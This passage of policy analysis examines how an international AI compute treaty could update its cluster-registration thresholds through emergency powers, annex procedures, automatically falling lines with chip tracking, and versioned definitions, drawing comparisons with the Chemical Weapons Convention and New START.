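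This is fast enough for most surprises, but it has two gaps. First, the emergency power covers the "size" of clusters but doesn't clearly cover link speeds. If a new training method made 50 Gbit/s sufficient for joint training, the Director-General could lower the registration line to 25,000 chips, which would bring B onto the register by itself. But the Director-General might not be able to lower the 100 Gbit/s figure. Second, parties have to update their registers only every 90 days, so an emergency change could expire before any newly covered owner had to declare anything. A treaty should set a deadline of perhaps ten days for declarations under an emergency change, and explicitly let the Director-General change the link speeds.

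Scher and colleagues see the council's consensus rule as protection against political pressure to weaken the agreement. The rule makes the agreement just as hard to strengthen, because a country can veto a new number that would cover its clusters. The treaty could make tightening easier than loosening, for instance by keeping an emergency change in force until the council agrees on a replacement. That would give the Director-General considerable power, and both governments might refuse to sign unless they could remove the official quickly. The draft already lets the council recall the Director-General.

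Arms-control treaties usually have a slower route for technical changes that is still easier than a full amendment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change to an annex is approved if the executive council recommends it and no state objects within 90 days, and it normally takes effect 180 days after approval. Three states proposed the first additions to the convention's lists of chemicals, the Novichok nerve agents and a related group, in October 2018, and the additions took effect in June 2020. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, the requirement would fall to about a sixth in that time, so an AI treaty also needs the emergency route.

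A number in an annex can still be hard to change. The 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia let a joint commission revise the protocol and its annexes if substantive rights and obligations stayed the same. Under a similar rule, lowering the registration line from 50,000 to 20,000 would create a new duty for the owner of a site like B, so a government could argue that the change required a full amendment. The text should state that the parties accept such changes in advance, perhaps within a range. Scher and colleagues also propose a review conference every three years, where parties could reset the range.

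Drafters might instead prefer a line that falls automatically. At the same rate, falling to a third of its level each year, the line would drop from 50,000 to 10,000 in about 18 months. Satellites stop being reliable at that size. *How to Catch a GPU* calls such a point an "enforcement breaking point" and argues that the search for hidden chips fails first as limits fall, while inspectors can track new chips from the factory at any cluster size. If that tracking works, inspectors need to search only for chips that existed when the treaty began. A treaty with a falling line should have chip tracking in place before the line reaches 10,000.

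Each change to the definition should have a start date and a version number, and every declaration should state which version it follows. If the threshold fell to 20,000 chips on 1 June, a register dated 31 May could correctly omit an unlinked site of 30,000 chips, but the same omission in a register dated 1 June would be a violation.
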